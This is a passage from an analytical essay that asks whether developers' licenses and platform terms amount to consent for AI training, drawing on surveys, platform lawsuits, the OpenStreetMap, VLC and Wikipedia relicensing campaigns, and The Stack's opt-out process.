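In Europe, GitHub relies on its "legitimate interest" in developing AI, rather than on consent, to process users' personal data. Both are among the grounds that EU and UK data protection law allows. Legitimate interest requires GitHub to weigh its interest against users' rights but not to get their agreement. This may be lawful, and it is more candid than treating a user's failure to change a setting as consent.

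### The Stack Overflow protest

In 2024 Stack Overflow made an agreement with OpenAI, and some users responded by altering or deleting their answers. This could achieve little under the terms, because the Creative Commons license on each answer and the company's own license were both irrevocable, and the company's license expressly continues after a user removes a post. Copies also existed outside the site, since the company had long released its posts as data dumps. The changes mostly hurt programmers looking for help.

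The protesters may have thought they could take their answers back if the company misbehaved, when in fact they had given them up for good. If so, the protest is evidence that even unusually careful and technical users didn't know what they had accepted. But some may have understood the terms and deleted their answers as a symbolic gesture, and the deletions alone don't show which users had misunderstood.

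Users had reasons beyond the terms themselves to believe that the company was looking after their work and didn't own it. Co-founder Joel Spolsky wrote in *Stack Exchange 2.0* (Joel on Software, 2010) that content on the network's new sites would be publicly owned "under a Creative Commons license, instead of being owned by individuals or businesses". Stack Exchange still describes users' posts as "given back to the community" in its trademark guidelines. A user who had read only these statements would conclude that her answers belonged to everyone and that the company had no more right to sell them than anyone else.

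The idea that the answers belong to everybody also partly supports the company, because OpenAI could then have used them without paying, under CC BY-SA or fair use. A contributor who was happy for any business to copy her answers can't easily object that one business paid for them, but she can object to the loss of the share-alike license's conditions. If the company's own license allows it to sell posts without those conditions, it sold OpenAI something that nobody else could get.

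The protesters may therefore have had different complaints. One user might dislike AI models, another might mind losing credit, and a third might think the money should have gone to the people who wrote the answers. Only the first is an objection to training itself. The protesters were also self-selected, and the far larger number of users who left their answers alone may have approved, not cared, or not heard about it.

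### Sites that sue over their users' posts

Platforms have sued companies for taking posts without a deal. SDNY Blog, which follows the federal courts in Manhattan, describes Reddit's suit against the AI search company Perplexity and several data scrapers. Reddit calls its archive "nearly two decades of human conversational data" and says it allows commercial use only under agreements that protect "Reddit and its users' rights".

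It isn't clear which of its users' rights Reddit means. Under its agreement, users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a non-exclusive license. In US law, generally only a copyright's owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, so Reddit can't sue as the owner of its users' posts. It can make its own claims, including one based on its terms, which ban scraping the site without its written consent, so the consent Perplexity lacked in this argument is Reddit's rather than the users'.

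Reddit regards the use of the developer's 2012 complaint about date formats as authorized if a company with a contract trains on it, and as theft if a scraper takes it. Nobody asked her in either case, and the post, the model and the effect on her could be identical. The difference is whether Reddit agreed and was paid.

Reddit could reply that its control still benefits users. A scraper has no obligations to anyone, whereas a contract can require the buyer to drop posts that users have deleted, or forbid it to identify anonymous posters. These protections would matter a lot to someone who once asked for advice about an illness or a divorce, and an individual user could never negotiate them. They are the strongest reason to want platforms to win such suits. But they only support trusting Reddit as a guardian, and a guardian acts for people because they haven't decided, or can't decide, for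 themselves, so the site's agreement still doesn't count as theirs.

wikiHow, whose how-to guides are largely the work of volunteers, sued OpenAI in August 2026. There too, the site's objection to training and its volunteers' objections are separate facts. A volunteer might be glad for a model to learn from a guide to unblocking a sink, since the point of writing it was to help people unblock sinks, while the site loses visitors who get the answer from a chatbot. Another volunteer might feel wronged and have no say in whether the site settles. If it does settle, and licenses the guides as part of the bargain, the volunteer's work ends up in the training data with the site's blessing.

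A clause in GitHub's 2026 terms leaves users out even more plainly. A company that collects public content from GitHub to train a commercial AI model gives up any terms of its own that would stop GitHub from collecting public data from its services for the same purpose. The clause exempts academic research and companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, so it is aimed at a handful of GitHub's largest rivals. If one of them trains on the developer's library, GitHub receives this concession. The developer, whose code gives GitHub this leverage, gets nothing, and the clause gives her no way to object.

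## What contributors say they meant

The users who deleted their Stack Overflow answers in 2024 were clearly unhappy, but nobody can tell from a deletion what the user had in mind when posting. Conboy, of the University of Galway, followed what the site's contributors wrote as the company announced its AI projects, and found complaints about attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. A strength of this method is that nobody prompted the complaints. But contributors who were content had little reason to write, so researchers have to ask them for their views.

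### Programmers on the use of their own code

The most detailed answers from programmers come from an online survey of 574 developers by Stalnaker and colleagues, which ran for six weeks from 21 January 2024. The 554 respondents who were familiar with AI code generation answered the questions about licensing and copyright, on five-point scales. The accepted version of the paper (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording and the counts, which the table below combines into three groups.

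| Statement | Displeased or disagree | Neutral | Pleased or agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's makers used my code as training data without my permission | 157 (28%) | 225 (41%) | 172 (31%) |
| A tool is creating new code that resembles mine | 80 (14%) | 246 (44%) | 228 (41%) |
| A developer whose code is copied should receive attribution | 63 (11%) | 101 (18%) | 390 (70%) |
| A developer whose code is copied should receive money | 189 (34%) | 169 (31%) | 196 (35%) |

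The largest group was neutral about training itself, and slightly more people were pleased than displeased. The only statement that drew wide agreement was about credit for copied code. That agreement fits the MIT License, which requires a notice on copies, but it doesn't show that developers expect credit when a model only learns from their code.

More people minded training than minded output that resembles their code. That is odd, because a missing notice matters most when a model reproduces something. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since of the two questions, only the one about training contained the words "without my permission". Stalnaker and colleagues also asked how people would feel if someone copied their prompt without permission, and 125 said they would be displeased. That is more than objected to output resembling their code, although presumably few programmers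 value their prompts more than their code.

The survey question's wording makes it hard to tell from the answers whether a license counts as consent, because a developer who thinks the MIT License already gives permission can't easily apply the question to MIT-licensed code. One respondent wrote that they would be happy if permission had been explicit, or implicit "through BSD-licensed code", and displeased otherwise. Another was fine with companies training on MIT-licensed projects but felt differently about proprietary code. Respondents could tick more than one kind of work, and 331 ticked proprietary development while 247 ticked open source. Some of the 157 who were displeased must have been thinking of an employer's private repository, which no open license covers.

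Stalnaker and colleagues conclude from the written comments that developers were often indifferent to AI training on their open-source code, or even pleased about it. These comments are the best direct evidence that some programmers treat a permissive license as covering training. The comments come only from people who chose to elaborate, so it is unclear how common this view is.

Eleven respondents wrote about payment for training. Four thought that open-source authors were owed nothing or had waived any claim, while another would feel wronged if their code was free and the model was not. That respondent's permission seems to depend on getting something back, much as a GPL author's does, whatever license the code carries. Respondents also disagreed about how developers should object to training. One thought that developers with strong opinions about AI "need to update their licenses to enforce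 those desires", and another thought anyone should be able to have their data removed, but didn't mention what the license allows.

### Who replied

To find respondents, Stalnaker and colleagues picked 30 GitHub repositories connected with AI coding tools, listed everyone who had bookmarked, watched, copied or contributed to one of them, and emailed the 30,659 people whose addresses were public. They received 772 replies, a response rate of about 2.5%.

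A rate that low limits what anyone can infer, even about the people on the mailing list. Suppose a fraction r of those contacted answer a question, and a fraction p of the answers are "displeased". If we assume nothing about the others, the share of displeased people among everyone contacted lies somewhere in this range:

r·p ≤ share ≤ r·p + (1 − r)

For the training question, r is 554/30,659, or about 0.018, and p is 0.283, so the range runs from 0.5% to 98.7%. The usual margin of error for a sample of 554 would be about four percentage points, but it assumes the people who replied were a random sample of those who received the email. The true share is surely nowhere near either extreme, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the roughly 30,000 people who didn't reply.

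People recruited because they had bookmarked AI coding tools probably like them more than other programmers do, and 497 of the 554 respondents had used such tools in their work. Stalnaker and colleagues acknowledge that frequent users may be overrepresented. This bias would make objections look rarer than they are, while the confusion with proprietary code would make objections to training on open-source code look more common. I don't see a good way to tell which effect is larger.

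The answers are also getting old. Stalnaker and colleagues collected them two years before publishing the journal version in January 2026. Only three respondents mentioned using AI agents, so most were thinking of a chatbot or a tool that completes lines of code. Someone who was pleased to have helped train an autocomplete tool might feel differently about a system that does a programmer's whole job.

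### Workshop participants and people who opted out

BigCode is a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Its main dataset, The Stack, consists of permissively licensed code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and workshops that project members held between January and March 2023. The 50 participants came mostly from North America and Europe, and project members met them through the Alan Turing Institute, the handbook community The Turing Way, and two public events, Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. Most felt neutral to positive about the use of their permissively licensed code to train language models. They preferred to know about the use and to have a choice, but no one interviewed wanted to remove their code.

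For *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues surveyed 32 practitioners, including six who had filed requests on GitHub to have their code removed from The Stack. These six stressed opt-in consent, meaning that a developer's code stays out of the training data until the developer agrees. Xu and colleagues also note that some developers who opted out had called the opt-out arrangement itself possibly illegal and morally wrong.

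The two groups differ mostly because of how the researchers found them. BigCode's members talked to people who attend open-data events, many of whom presumably publish things because they want others to use them. They also showed participants a tool they had built for checking the dataset, and it is awkward to tell a host that the whole project is a mistake. Xu and colleagues invited their six participants because they had already objected. Neither group can show how many developers would object.

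Even a random sample of 50 developers would provide little information about rare opinions. If 6% of all developers wanted their code out of training sets, a sample that size would include none of them about one time in twenty. Six percent of the people with code in a large training set could still be many people.

The circumstances differed too. Workshop participants were judging an open project that published its data and let developers opt out. The six had discovered that somebody had already taken their code, and had to spend time getting it removed. A developer could move from the first group to the second without changing their principles, just by finding one of their old repositories in a dataset nobody had mentioned.

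BigCode also asked people why they wanted to leave. Hughes and colleagues list the recurring reasons:

- They preferred opt-in.
- They thought it unfair to use their code without paying for it.
- They worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them.
- They thought their code was too poor to train on.
- Their code contained personal information.

A person could give either of the last two reasons while accepting that the license permits training. For example, they might just be embarrassed by their bad code. So a count of removal requests overstates how many people reject the license as consent, at least among those who knew they could ask. It also leaves out everyone who would have objected but never heard of the dataset.

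Xu and colleagues' other results come from all 32 practitioners, who included researchers, contributors to code models and ordinary users of them. Respondents cared most about intellectual property, environmental sustainability and the rights of the people whose data goes into the models. Most thought that existing code models matched their idea of ethical sourcing only partly or not at all. Most would accept some loss of accuracy to get an ethically sourced model, but no more than 10%, so their support for consent had a limit.

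At the end, 24 of the 32 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that taking the survey had improved their understanding of ethical sourcing. These specialists therefore probably formed some of the opinions they reported while answering the questions, which makes their answers harder to interpret.

### The public, AI practitioners and authors

Loakman and Lin asked the public and AI practitioners whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent", giving social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples. This differs slightly from their own summary of the question. The wording doesn't mention copyright holders, licenses or the respondent's own work. Someone reading it in 2025 might well have pictured a family video, and few would have thought of a spreadsheet library whose author had already given everyone permission to copy it.

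Practitioners and the public both mostly opposed such training, but the public opposed it far more strongly, and the gap is large enough to take seriously even in a small, self-selected sample. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to contact rights holders, and that faster development may benefit their pay and careers. Technical knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since about 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

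The 90% opposition among the public and Stalnaker and colleagues' finding that 28% of developers would be displeased come from different samples and different questions. Loakman and Lin asked what companies should be allowed to do, while Stalnaker and colleagues asked how people would feel about their own code. A developer might be glad that others used their code and still think people should ask first. BigCode's workshop participants took roughly this view, since they valued having a choice and then chose to leave their code in.

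If this pattern is common, many contributors want to be asked and far fewer want to refuse. Even if most would have said yes, a company that never asked them doesn't have their consent, just as taking a car without asking is wrong even if the owner would have lent it. The company can fairly argue that it did most contributors little harm, but that is a separate defense from consent.

Academic authors answered similarly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI?* (2025) reports on survey responses from more than 850 academic book authors across a range of fields and institutions. Most did not oppose generative AI, but they strongly favored consent, attribution and compensation as conditions for using their work. The responses were qualitative, so they are better evidence of people's reasons than of exact proportions.

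The survey concerned in-copyright books that AI companies had used without a license. A programmer who wants to be asked before MIT-licensed code is used may be contradicting a permission already given to the public, but these authors had given no such permission. The post also calls on universities and publishers to lead in developing licensing arrangements. Those arrangements could get authors paid, but an author whose publisher decides whether to license a book is not much closer to consenting than a Reddit user whose posts the site sells.

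The largest set of responses comes from a British government consultation on copyright and AI, which received 11,514. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites the results from the government's December 2025 progress statement. Of the 10,112 responses submitted through the online portal, 88% supported requiring AI companies to get a license by default. Only 3% supported the government's preferred model, which would let companies train on works unless rights holders opted out.

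The book's blurb describes this as 88% of UK creators, which the figure can't support, because people with no strong view tend not to answer consultations. The result is an impressive sign of how strongly the objectors feel, but it is weak evidence of what an illustrator who never heard of the consultation thinks. It is even weaker evidence of what anyone meant by an existing license, since the question was about what the law should be.

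Woodbridge and O'Hare compare the 88% with an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, in which 86% used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, so its survey warrants some caution, but the two figures are compatible because people can use a product without approving of how its makers got their material.

### How well people understand their licenses

Someone who misunderstands a license may permit things without meaning to. Almeida, Murphy and Wilson (2017), in *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?*, tested developers' understanding with seven short stories about programmers. In one, John builds a to-do list application for his own use with a database library, and respondents had to decide whether the library's license allowed this. In later stories he publishes the application and then wants to sell a new one. The library was licensed under version 3 of the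 GPL, the LGPL (a weaker form of copyleft) or the Mozilla Public License, whose copyleft applies file by file. For each case, respondents could answer yes, no or unsure.

Almeida and colleagues compared the answers of 375 respondents, mostly developers, with those of an intellectual property lawyer with long experience of open source. The respondents agreed with the lawyer in 26 of 42 licensing cases (62%). They did well when a case involved one license and struggled when it combined several.

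This result moderately supports treating a license as consent. A developer who releases her own small library under one license needs to understand only that license, and respondents handled such cases well. But the survey may slightly overstate how well developers understand licenses. The researchers recruited through Twitter and mailing lists, and 93% of the participants had at least three years' experience. Only 375 of the 825 people who started the survey finished it, and those who found the cases confusing had good reason to quit.

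The respondents were also answering as users of other people's code. Knowing whether John may sell his application is related to, but not quite the same as, knowing what one gives away by choosing the same license. Choosing a license for one's own work is harder than checking what someone else's license forbids, because it requires imagining what strangers will do with the work that the license doesn't forbid.

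No one can currently run an equivalent test on AI training because lawyers don't agree on the answers. A developer in 2012 could have understood the MIT License as well as any lawyer and still not have known whether she was permitting a company to train on her code, because that depended on future developments and unsettled law.

In a survey by Stalnaker and colleagues, 52 of the 497 respondents who used AI coding tools in their work said they always read the terms of service in full, and 127 said they never even skimmed them. The rest skimmed, or read some terms in full depending on the tool. People probably exaggerate how much they read, so the true reading rates may be lower. One interviewee, who worked at a startup, had no time to read terms of service and expected to hear online if any were bad. Only 68 of the 574 respondents had any formal training in copyright or the legal side of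 code generation.

This applies more to GitHub's or Reddit's terms than to the MIT License, which is three short paragraphs long and which developers choose themselves. Relying on other people to point out problems is fairly sensible, but it only works for uses that somebody has already noticed.

### Present attitudes and past intentions

None of these researchers asked people what they meant when they chose their licenses. Stalnaker and colleagues asked respondents how they would feel if they learned that a tool's makers had used their code. They did not ask which license the code was under, when the respondent chose it, or whether an employer chose it instead.

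A survey answer given in 2024 doesn't show what a contributor meant by a license chosen in 2012. Suppose the developer of the spreadsheet library had received the survey email in January 2024 and ticked "somewhat displeased". She might have meant in 2012 to let anyone do anything, then changed her mind after losing a client to a coding assistant. She might have pictured only programmers using the library, in which case her displeasure matches what she meant all along. Or she might have pasted in the license without thinking and formed her first opinion while reading the question. "Somewhat pleased" would be no clearer, since it could come from someone who would have refused in 2012 and has since come to like Copilot.

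If the scope of a permission depends on what its giver intended, it depends on what she intended when she gave it, and changing her mind later does not alter it. Present attitudes are much more useful for decisions about the next training run, because they are good evidence of what people would say if asked now.

Stalnaker and colleagues report as a finding that developers and others "did not intend for or anticipate" the mass collection of their data. The support for this is thin. The claim appears in a discussion of leaked passwords and private information, and rests mainly on one respondent's remark that developers hadn't realized someone would "hoover up" such material. Most people very likely didn't anticipate the collection, but that doesn't show they intended their licenses to rule it out, and nobody had asked them whether they did.

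The closest evidence seems to be an older survey by Vendome and colleagues, which Almeida and colleagues describe. Vendome and colleagues asked 138 developers from projects whose license had changed how they had picked their licenses and why they had switched. Both the questions and the respondents are relevant here, but a project that changes its license has usually had an argument about it, so these developers had probably thought harder about licensing than most.

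Asking people directly what they meant in 2012 has its own difficulty, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. A programmer who is angry about Copilot may sincerely recall having meant their code only for fellow programmers, and one who uses it every day may just as sincerely recall having wanted the code to go everywhere.

### A study that would come closer

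A better study would select participants through their licenses rather than their interest in AI. Researchers could randomly sample repositories whose owners added a license file before June 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot, taking similar numbers for each major license. Version-control records show who added the file and when, so the researchers could contact that person and exclude code that belongs to an employer.

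Before contacting developers, the researchers would read what each one wrote around the time they chose the license. Some developers explain a license in a commit message, in the project's description, or in a discussion with a user who asked for different terms. Two researchers could classify these remarks independently, without knowing what the developer thinks today. Most repositories will contain nothing useful, but where a remark exists, the researchers can check the developer's later memory against it.

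The interview should leave AI until the end. It could start with why the developer chose that license, which others they considered, and whom they pictured using the code. The interviewer would then ask about uses that were already possible in 2012, such as a bank or an arms manufacturer running the library, a rival selling it, and a university researcher computing statistics over thousands of repositories without running any of the code.

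The researcher's project is the most informative of these because, like training, it treats the code as material for study rather than as a working program, but it was already familiar at the time. A developer who says "of course, that's what the license is for" probably meant to permit any use of the code, while one who is surprised that the license might cover the project probably had only the program in mind. The arms manufacturer example instead tests whether the developer had accepted uses they disliked.

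The interviewer would then bring up code models for the first time, asking separately what the developer thinks now, what they would have said in 2012, and whether the possibility had occurred to them. To estimate how much present feelings affect these memories, the interviewer could ask a random half of the participants about their present feelings first. If that half remembers narrower intentions than the other half, the difference is a rough measure of the distortion.

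Such interviews would be slow, so researchers would have to settle for a few hundred. But persistence in recruiting people matters more here than the number interviewed. If the researchers approached 600 people and persuaded 60% to take part, and 28% of those had meant to exclude uses like training, the share among all 600 would be between 17% and 57%, whatever the other 40% had meant. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the 0.5% to 98.7% that an emailed questionnaire left open.

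I expect the most common answer to be some version of "I never thought about it". That would be a real finding, but it wouldn't settle whether a general permission should be read widely or narrowly. The answers about the bank, the rival and the researcher would help more, because they show what kind of permission the developer thought they were giving.

The problem of memory would be easier to handle for people choosing a license today. GitHub offers a menu of licenses to anyone who creates a repository, and it could add an optional question about how the person expects others to use the code. In five or ten years, after some unforeseen use has appeared, researchers could ask the same people what they remember expecting and compare the two answers. The comparison couldn't recover what anyone meant in 2012, but it would show how far to trust people's memories of what they meant.

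## Asking again: relicensing campaigns and opt-out lists

Interviews could show what a sample of contributors meant, but a company that wants permission needs answers from the particular people whose work it uses. The obvious way to get them is to ask, as several open projects did when they changed their licenses. Those changes had nothing to do with AI, but each project had to deal with people who had contributed years earlier under other terms and decide what to do about those who never replied.

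### OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw. Its data was originally under CC BY-SA 2.0, although Creative Commons did not recommend its licenses for databases at the time. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *We Are Changing The License* (2010) explains that this caused trouble because copyright protects data poorly, particularly in the United States, and because nobody could say how far share-alike reached when a book combined the map with other layers. Only the thousands of contributors could settle such questions. The replacement, the Open Database License (ODbL), is also share-alike but was written for data.

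In December 2009 the Foundation's members voted on the change. About 55% took part, and 89% of them voted in favor. The vote only decided whether to ask the mappers. The Foundation still needed each mapper's agreement before it could release that person's work under the new license.

According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan*, the project increased in stages the pressure on mappers to answer. New users accepted the new terms at sign-up from May 2010. In August existing mappers could agree voluntarily, on a page that offered only an "accept" button. From April 2011 anyone who logged in had to accept or decline before continuing. The licensing group then emailed people who had not answered and approached those who had declined. In June it shut out every account that had not accepted.

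In February 2012 OpenStreetMap expected to lose 1.9% of its "ways", the lines representing roads, rivers and boundaries. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Contact And Remap Campaign* (2012) asked mappers to write to undecided people in their own area, and to log each contact so that nobody got too many messages. That July a program deleted the data of everyone who had not agreed. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License* gives the final loss as about 1% and the date of the new license as 12 September.

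The Foundation counted more than 340,000 acceptances. That total seems to include people who joined after May 2010 and had to accept the terms to get an account. The Foundation's page doesn't include the number who declined or never answered. Some existing mappers probably accepted only so they could keep editing.

OpenStreetMap lost only 1% of its data, but the loss did serious damage in some places. In a comment under OpenStreetMap's *Automated redactions complete* (2012), a mapper wrote that most of the lost data probably came from early contributors who had left without hearing about the change. These contributors had mapped the most important roads first, so some places lost stretches of motorway and entire villages. Poland and Australia were the worst affected. Leaving 1% of the files out of a training set would hardly affect the model, so an AI company has less reason than OpenStreetMap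 had to worry about people who don't answer.

Mappers who refused OpenStreetMap's new license kept their work from being released under it, but they did not withdraw the permission they had already given. Old copies of the map that include their work are still available under CC BY-SA. A programmer who refuses AI training today is in much the same position, because the MIT License on her code still lets everyone else use it.

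### VLC

VLC is a free media player that the French nonprofit VideoLAN coordinates. In 2011 Jean-Baptiste Kempf, one of its developers, set out to move its engine from the GPL to the LGPL, the weaker copyleft license, so that companies could use it in programs not under the GPL. Each author had kept the rights to their own code. Kempf (2011), in *LGPL and VLC*, told contributors that a single patch made them an author, and that the project preferred a refusal to no reply.

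The core of the engine was fairly easy to relicense because about two dozen people had written most of it, and Kempf was still in touch with the majority of them. Two weeks after the first message, Kempf reported in *State of LGPL relicensing* (2011) that the very large majority of about 180 people had agreed. During the process, VideoLAN said that nobody had objected, though some people were hard to reach.

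The playback modules were harder to relicense, with about 300 developers and 300,000 lines of code. Kempf writes in *How to properly(?) relicense a large open source project* that a quarter of first emails typically bounced, a quarter brought agreement within days, and half got no answer. After a second and third email, about half the people had agreed. Kempf then looked for the others through LinkedIn, their friends and their bosses, and counts turning up at someone's workplace among the "clearly bad" methods.

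By the end, Kempf had 230 agreements, probably from more than half of the people who had written code for VLC. The project did not relicense the code of those who never answered. Kempf deleted some of it, rewrote some, and moved some into separate files. About 230,000 lines of modules ended up under the LGPL, and about 150,000 stayed under the GPL.

Many of those who replied said they didn't care which license the code was under as long as it was open source, and quite a few were surprised to get an email, some because they had made only one small change. Both reactions support the idea that some contributors give a general permission and don't expect anyone to come back to them. But Kempf was asking them to choose between two open licenses. Someone who accepts either might still object to a closed model being trained on their code, so a company couldn't reuse these answers as consent to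 training.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's text was originally licensed under the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), version 1.2 "or any later version". This clause, which TLDRLegal reproduces, works like the one in the GPL. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wanted to move to CC BY-SA, so it negotiated a new version of the GFDL with the Free Software Foundation. According to The Signpost's *GFDL 1.3 released, will allow Wikimedia migration to Creative Commons license* (2008), the new version let wiki operators republish their wikis' content under CC BY-SA if they did so by 1 August 2009.

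Legally, then, Wikimedia didn't have to ask its editors, but it held a vote. According to *Licensing vote begins* (Phoebe, 2009), anyone with at least 25 edits before 15 March 2009 could take part, and a banner told logged-in editors about the vote. The proposal also required authors to accept a link to the article as sufficient credit. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia community votes 75% in favor of CC BY-SA* (2009) reports 17,462 votes, with 13,242 in favor, 1,829 against and 2,391 for "no opinion". The board then passed a resolution, according to *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed* (Phoebe, 2009).

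The 1,829 people who voted against relicensing had their text relicensed anyway. So did people who had made only a few edits, had edited without an account, or had left before the banner appeared. The vote is good evidence of what active editors wanted, but it can't show that the others agreed. Permission to relicense came from the words "or any later version", by which authors had agreed in advance to let the Free Software Foundation set new terms.

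That resembles broad consent in medicine, except that it names a trustee instead of describing a range of studies. The Free Software Foundation could publish a GPL version that expressly permits AI training, perhaps on condition that the model is free, and anyone could immediately apply it to old code released under "any later version". The MIT License has no such clause, so this wouldn't work for the 2012 developer's spreadsheet library.

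### Authors who are hard to ask

Before writing to anyone, Kempf had to work out who the authors were. Old version-control systems recorded who had saved a change, but not always who had written it. Some contributors used pseudonyms or had changed addresses, and some code came from other media players. Kempf searched the project line by line, then went through the commit messages for names.

Some authors will have died. Copyright usually lasts for decades after an author's death, so their heirs can grant a license if they know they own the copyright in the code, but they can't say what the author would have thought about AI.

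Several VLC contributors had used corporate email addresses, so Kempf also asked companies for permission, including the BBC and the French phone operator SFR. All of them cooperated, which gave VideoLAN the rights it needed. But an employer's permission doesn't establish the programmer's moral consent.

Shared authorship makes complete agreement unlikely. If each of n authors agrees independently with probability p, all of them agree with probability pⁿ. At the 50% that Kempf reached after three emails, a project with ten authors would get everyone's agreement about once in a thousand attempts. Even at 90%, the chance is only about 35%. The real odds are probably better because people who work on the same project influence each other, but VLC succeeded mainly because Kempf could work around the code of people who didn't answer. A company building a training set can do without their code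 more easily, since leaving out a file doesn't break anything.

It may also be unclear whether someone has already answered. On OpenStreetMap's wiki, a user called beldin had declared their contributions to be in the public domain. According to another commenter, the program deleted all of beldin's data anyway and made the map of Adelaide useless. A reply said that the OpenStreetMap account of that name had not agreed to the change. If the same person held both accounts, OpenStreetMap deleted work that its author had already given to everybody, though the mistake was at least on the side of caution. A project that automates its decisions has to prefer the formal record.

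Kempf was writing to fellow contributors, and a stranger would get a much lower response rate. The 2024 survey of developers on GitHub got replies from about 2.5% of the people emailed. GitHub is closer to OpenStreetMap's position, because it could ask each account holder at their next login and wait for a click. But when it changed its terms in 2026, it treated continued use as agreement.

### How The Stack handles removal

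BigCode's dataset, The Stack, is probably the best-documented attempt to combine old licenses with a new chance to refuse. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *The Stack* as 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code. They acknowledge that people chose many of the licenses before the recent progress in code models, and they give this as the reason for letting repository owners opt out.

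BigCode first filtered code by license. Its *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that the team downloaded files from 137 million public repositories, ran software to detect their licenses, and left out the roughly 81% of repositories where the software found none. The rule for files was looser. BigCode kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive license, so a GPL file copied into a project marked MIT could pass.

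In November 2022 BigCode released Am I in The Stack, a tool that lets developers check whether The Stack dataset includes their repositories and links to a pre-filled removal request on GitHub. BigCode checks that the request comes from the account that owns the repository, removes the code from the next release, and stores the request so that later versions leave the code out too. BigCode's *Datasets* adds that owners can ask for the removal of some or all of their repositories, as well as their commits and bug reports. People who download the dataset must agree to move to the newest usable version.

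When BigCode processed the data for its StarCoder model, released in May 2023, 44 people had opted out. Some objected to the principle of opting out, while others had practical worries such as personal information in their files. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* later counted 1,664 issues in the repository for these requests. An issue may not be a valid request, and one person can open several, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

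BigCode planned a release every three months but warned that the schedule might change. According to the release log for BigCode's *The Stack*, version 1.2 covered opt-out requests made by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 covered those made before 29 July 2026. Someone who asked in March 2023 to leave the first series of the dataset therefore waited more than three years. Version 1.3 also dropped the repositories of users who were no longer on GitHub, which is sensible because the opt-out tool requires a GitHub account.

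Only a repository's owner can have its code removed from The Stack. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum thread of the Linux project NixOS, a contributor asks an administrator to file a request, because contributors can't do so for the organization. Another participant asks why anyone who objects would contribute to an MIT-licensed project. A third encourages companies to train on his or her contributions, since the models will then be better at Nix, the project's language. The project can't satisfy both this participant and those who want to opt out, because its decision covers everyone's code.

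Hughes and colleagues recognize that copies are a further problem. Open licenses let anyone copy code into another repository, and the original owner's opt-out request doesn't cover the copy. If the 2012 developer opts out, her spreadsheet library may stay in the dataset under the names of people who reused it as her license allowed.

Hughes and colleagues also say that BigCode kept only licenses without an attribution clause, because nobody could guarantee that a model would credit the author. The principle is good, since it leaves out authors whose conditions the project can't meet, but the dataset doesn't follow it. A LibreTranslate forum post titled *The Stack* names MIT and Apache 2.0 as examples of licenses that passed the filter, and both require people who pass on the code to keep its copyright notice. BigCode's terms of use also require downloaders to obey attribution clauses "when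 relevant". Perhaps Hughes and colleagues meant something narrower, such as the clause in the oldest BSD license that required credit in advertisements. Under the ordinary meaning of attribution, though, the principle would have excluded most of the best-known permissive licenses. BigCode did release search tools that let users look for the source of a model's output, and these partly meet the attribution condition if people use them.

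The third series of the dataset depends much more on the opt-out. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes 224 million repositories and includes files for which the software detected no license. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on the release, notes that such files carry no public right of reuse. The people who wrote them can still ask for removal, but the opt-out is their only protection. In the first version, it was an extra protection for people who had already given some permission.

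### What silence proves

The projects treated people who didn't answer in quite different ways.

| Project | What happened to their work | Permission relied on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | Deleted from the live map | New agreement from each mapper |
| VLC | Left under the GPL, or replaced | New agreement from each author |
| Wikipedia | Relicensed | The "any later version" clause |
| The Stack, first series | Kept | A permissive license on at least one copy |
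| The Stack, third series | Kept | A permissive license, or none |

OpenStreetMap and VLC had to treat silence as refusal because they lacked the rights to do otherwise. BigCode believed that the licenses already allowed its use, so it could present the opt-out as a courtesy. That is a reasonable defense of the first series, but it relies on the license rather than on anyone's silence.

Silence can count as consent when people have heard the question, know how their silence will be taken, and can easily object. If a choir leader announces at a rehearsal that next week's will be on Thursday unless someone objects, the singers in the room have agreed if they say nothing, but a singer at home with flu has not. Most people whose code is in The Stack are like the absent singer. BigCode's published timeline lists online announcements, webinars and meetups, but no messages to individual repository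 owners.

The number of requests is therefore almost no guide to how many people object. It is the product of the number of people with code in the dataset, the share of them who have heard of it, the share of those who object, and the share of objectors who ask. If a thousand of these people had heard of The Stack by early 2023, then 44 requests would mean that 4.4% objected if every objector asked, or 44% if only one in ten did. Nobody knows what share had heard of the dataset, so the increase from 44 people to more than a thousand requests could just mean that more people had heard of it.

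Defenders of opting out can accept this and still prefer it, because either default will misjudge some people. Let s be the share of silent contributors who would object, h the harm of including someone who objects, and b what is lost by leaving out someone who doesn't. Including everyone who is silent does less damage when

s · h < (1 − s) · b

None of the people BigCode interviewed wanted to remove their code, which suggests that the share of contributors who would object may be small. But the harm of including an objector's code falls on the contributor, while most of the benefit of including code goes to the company and its customers. A programmer who is willing to be included loses very little if a dataset leaves her out. The argument for including code unless someone opts out is strongest for open models, since more of the benefit is public. Because it rests on weighing interests, it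 is not evidence that silent people consented.

European Union law allows commercial data mining of copyrighted works by default. Rights holders who want to opt out under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for works online means in a machine-readable form. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms as examples. Lawyers disagree about whether a sentence in plain English is machine-readable now that software can understand it.

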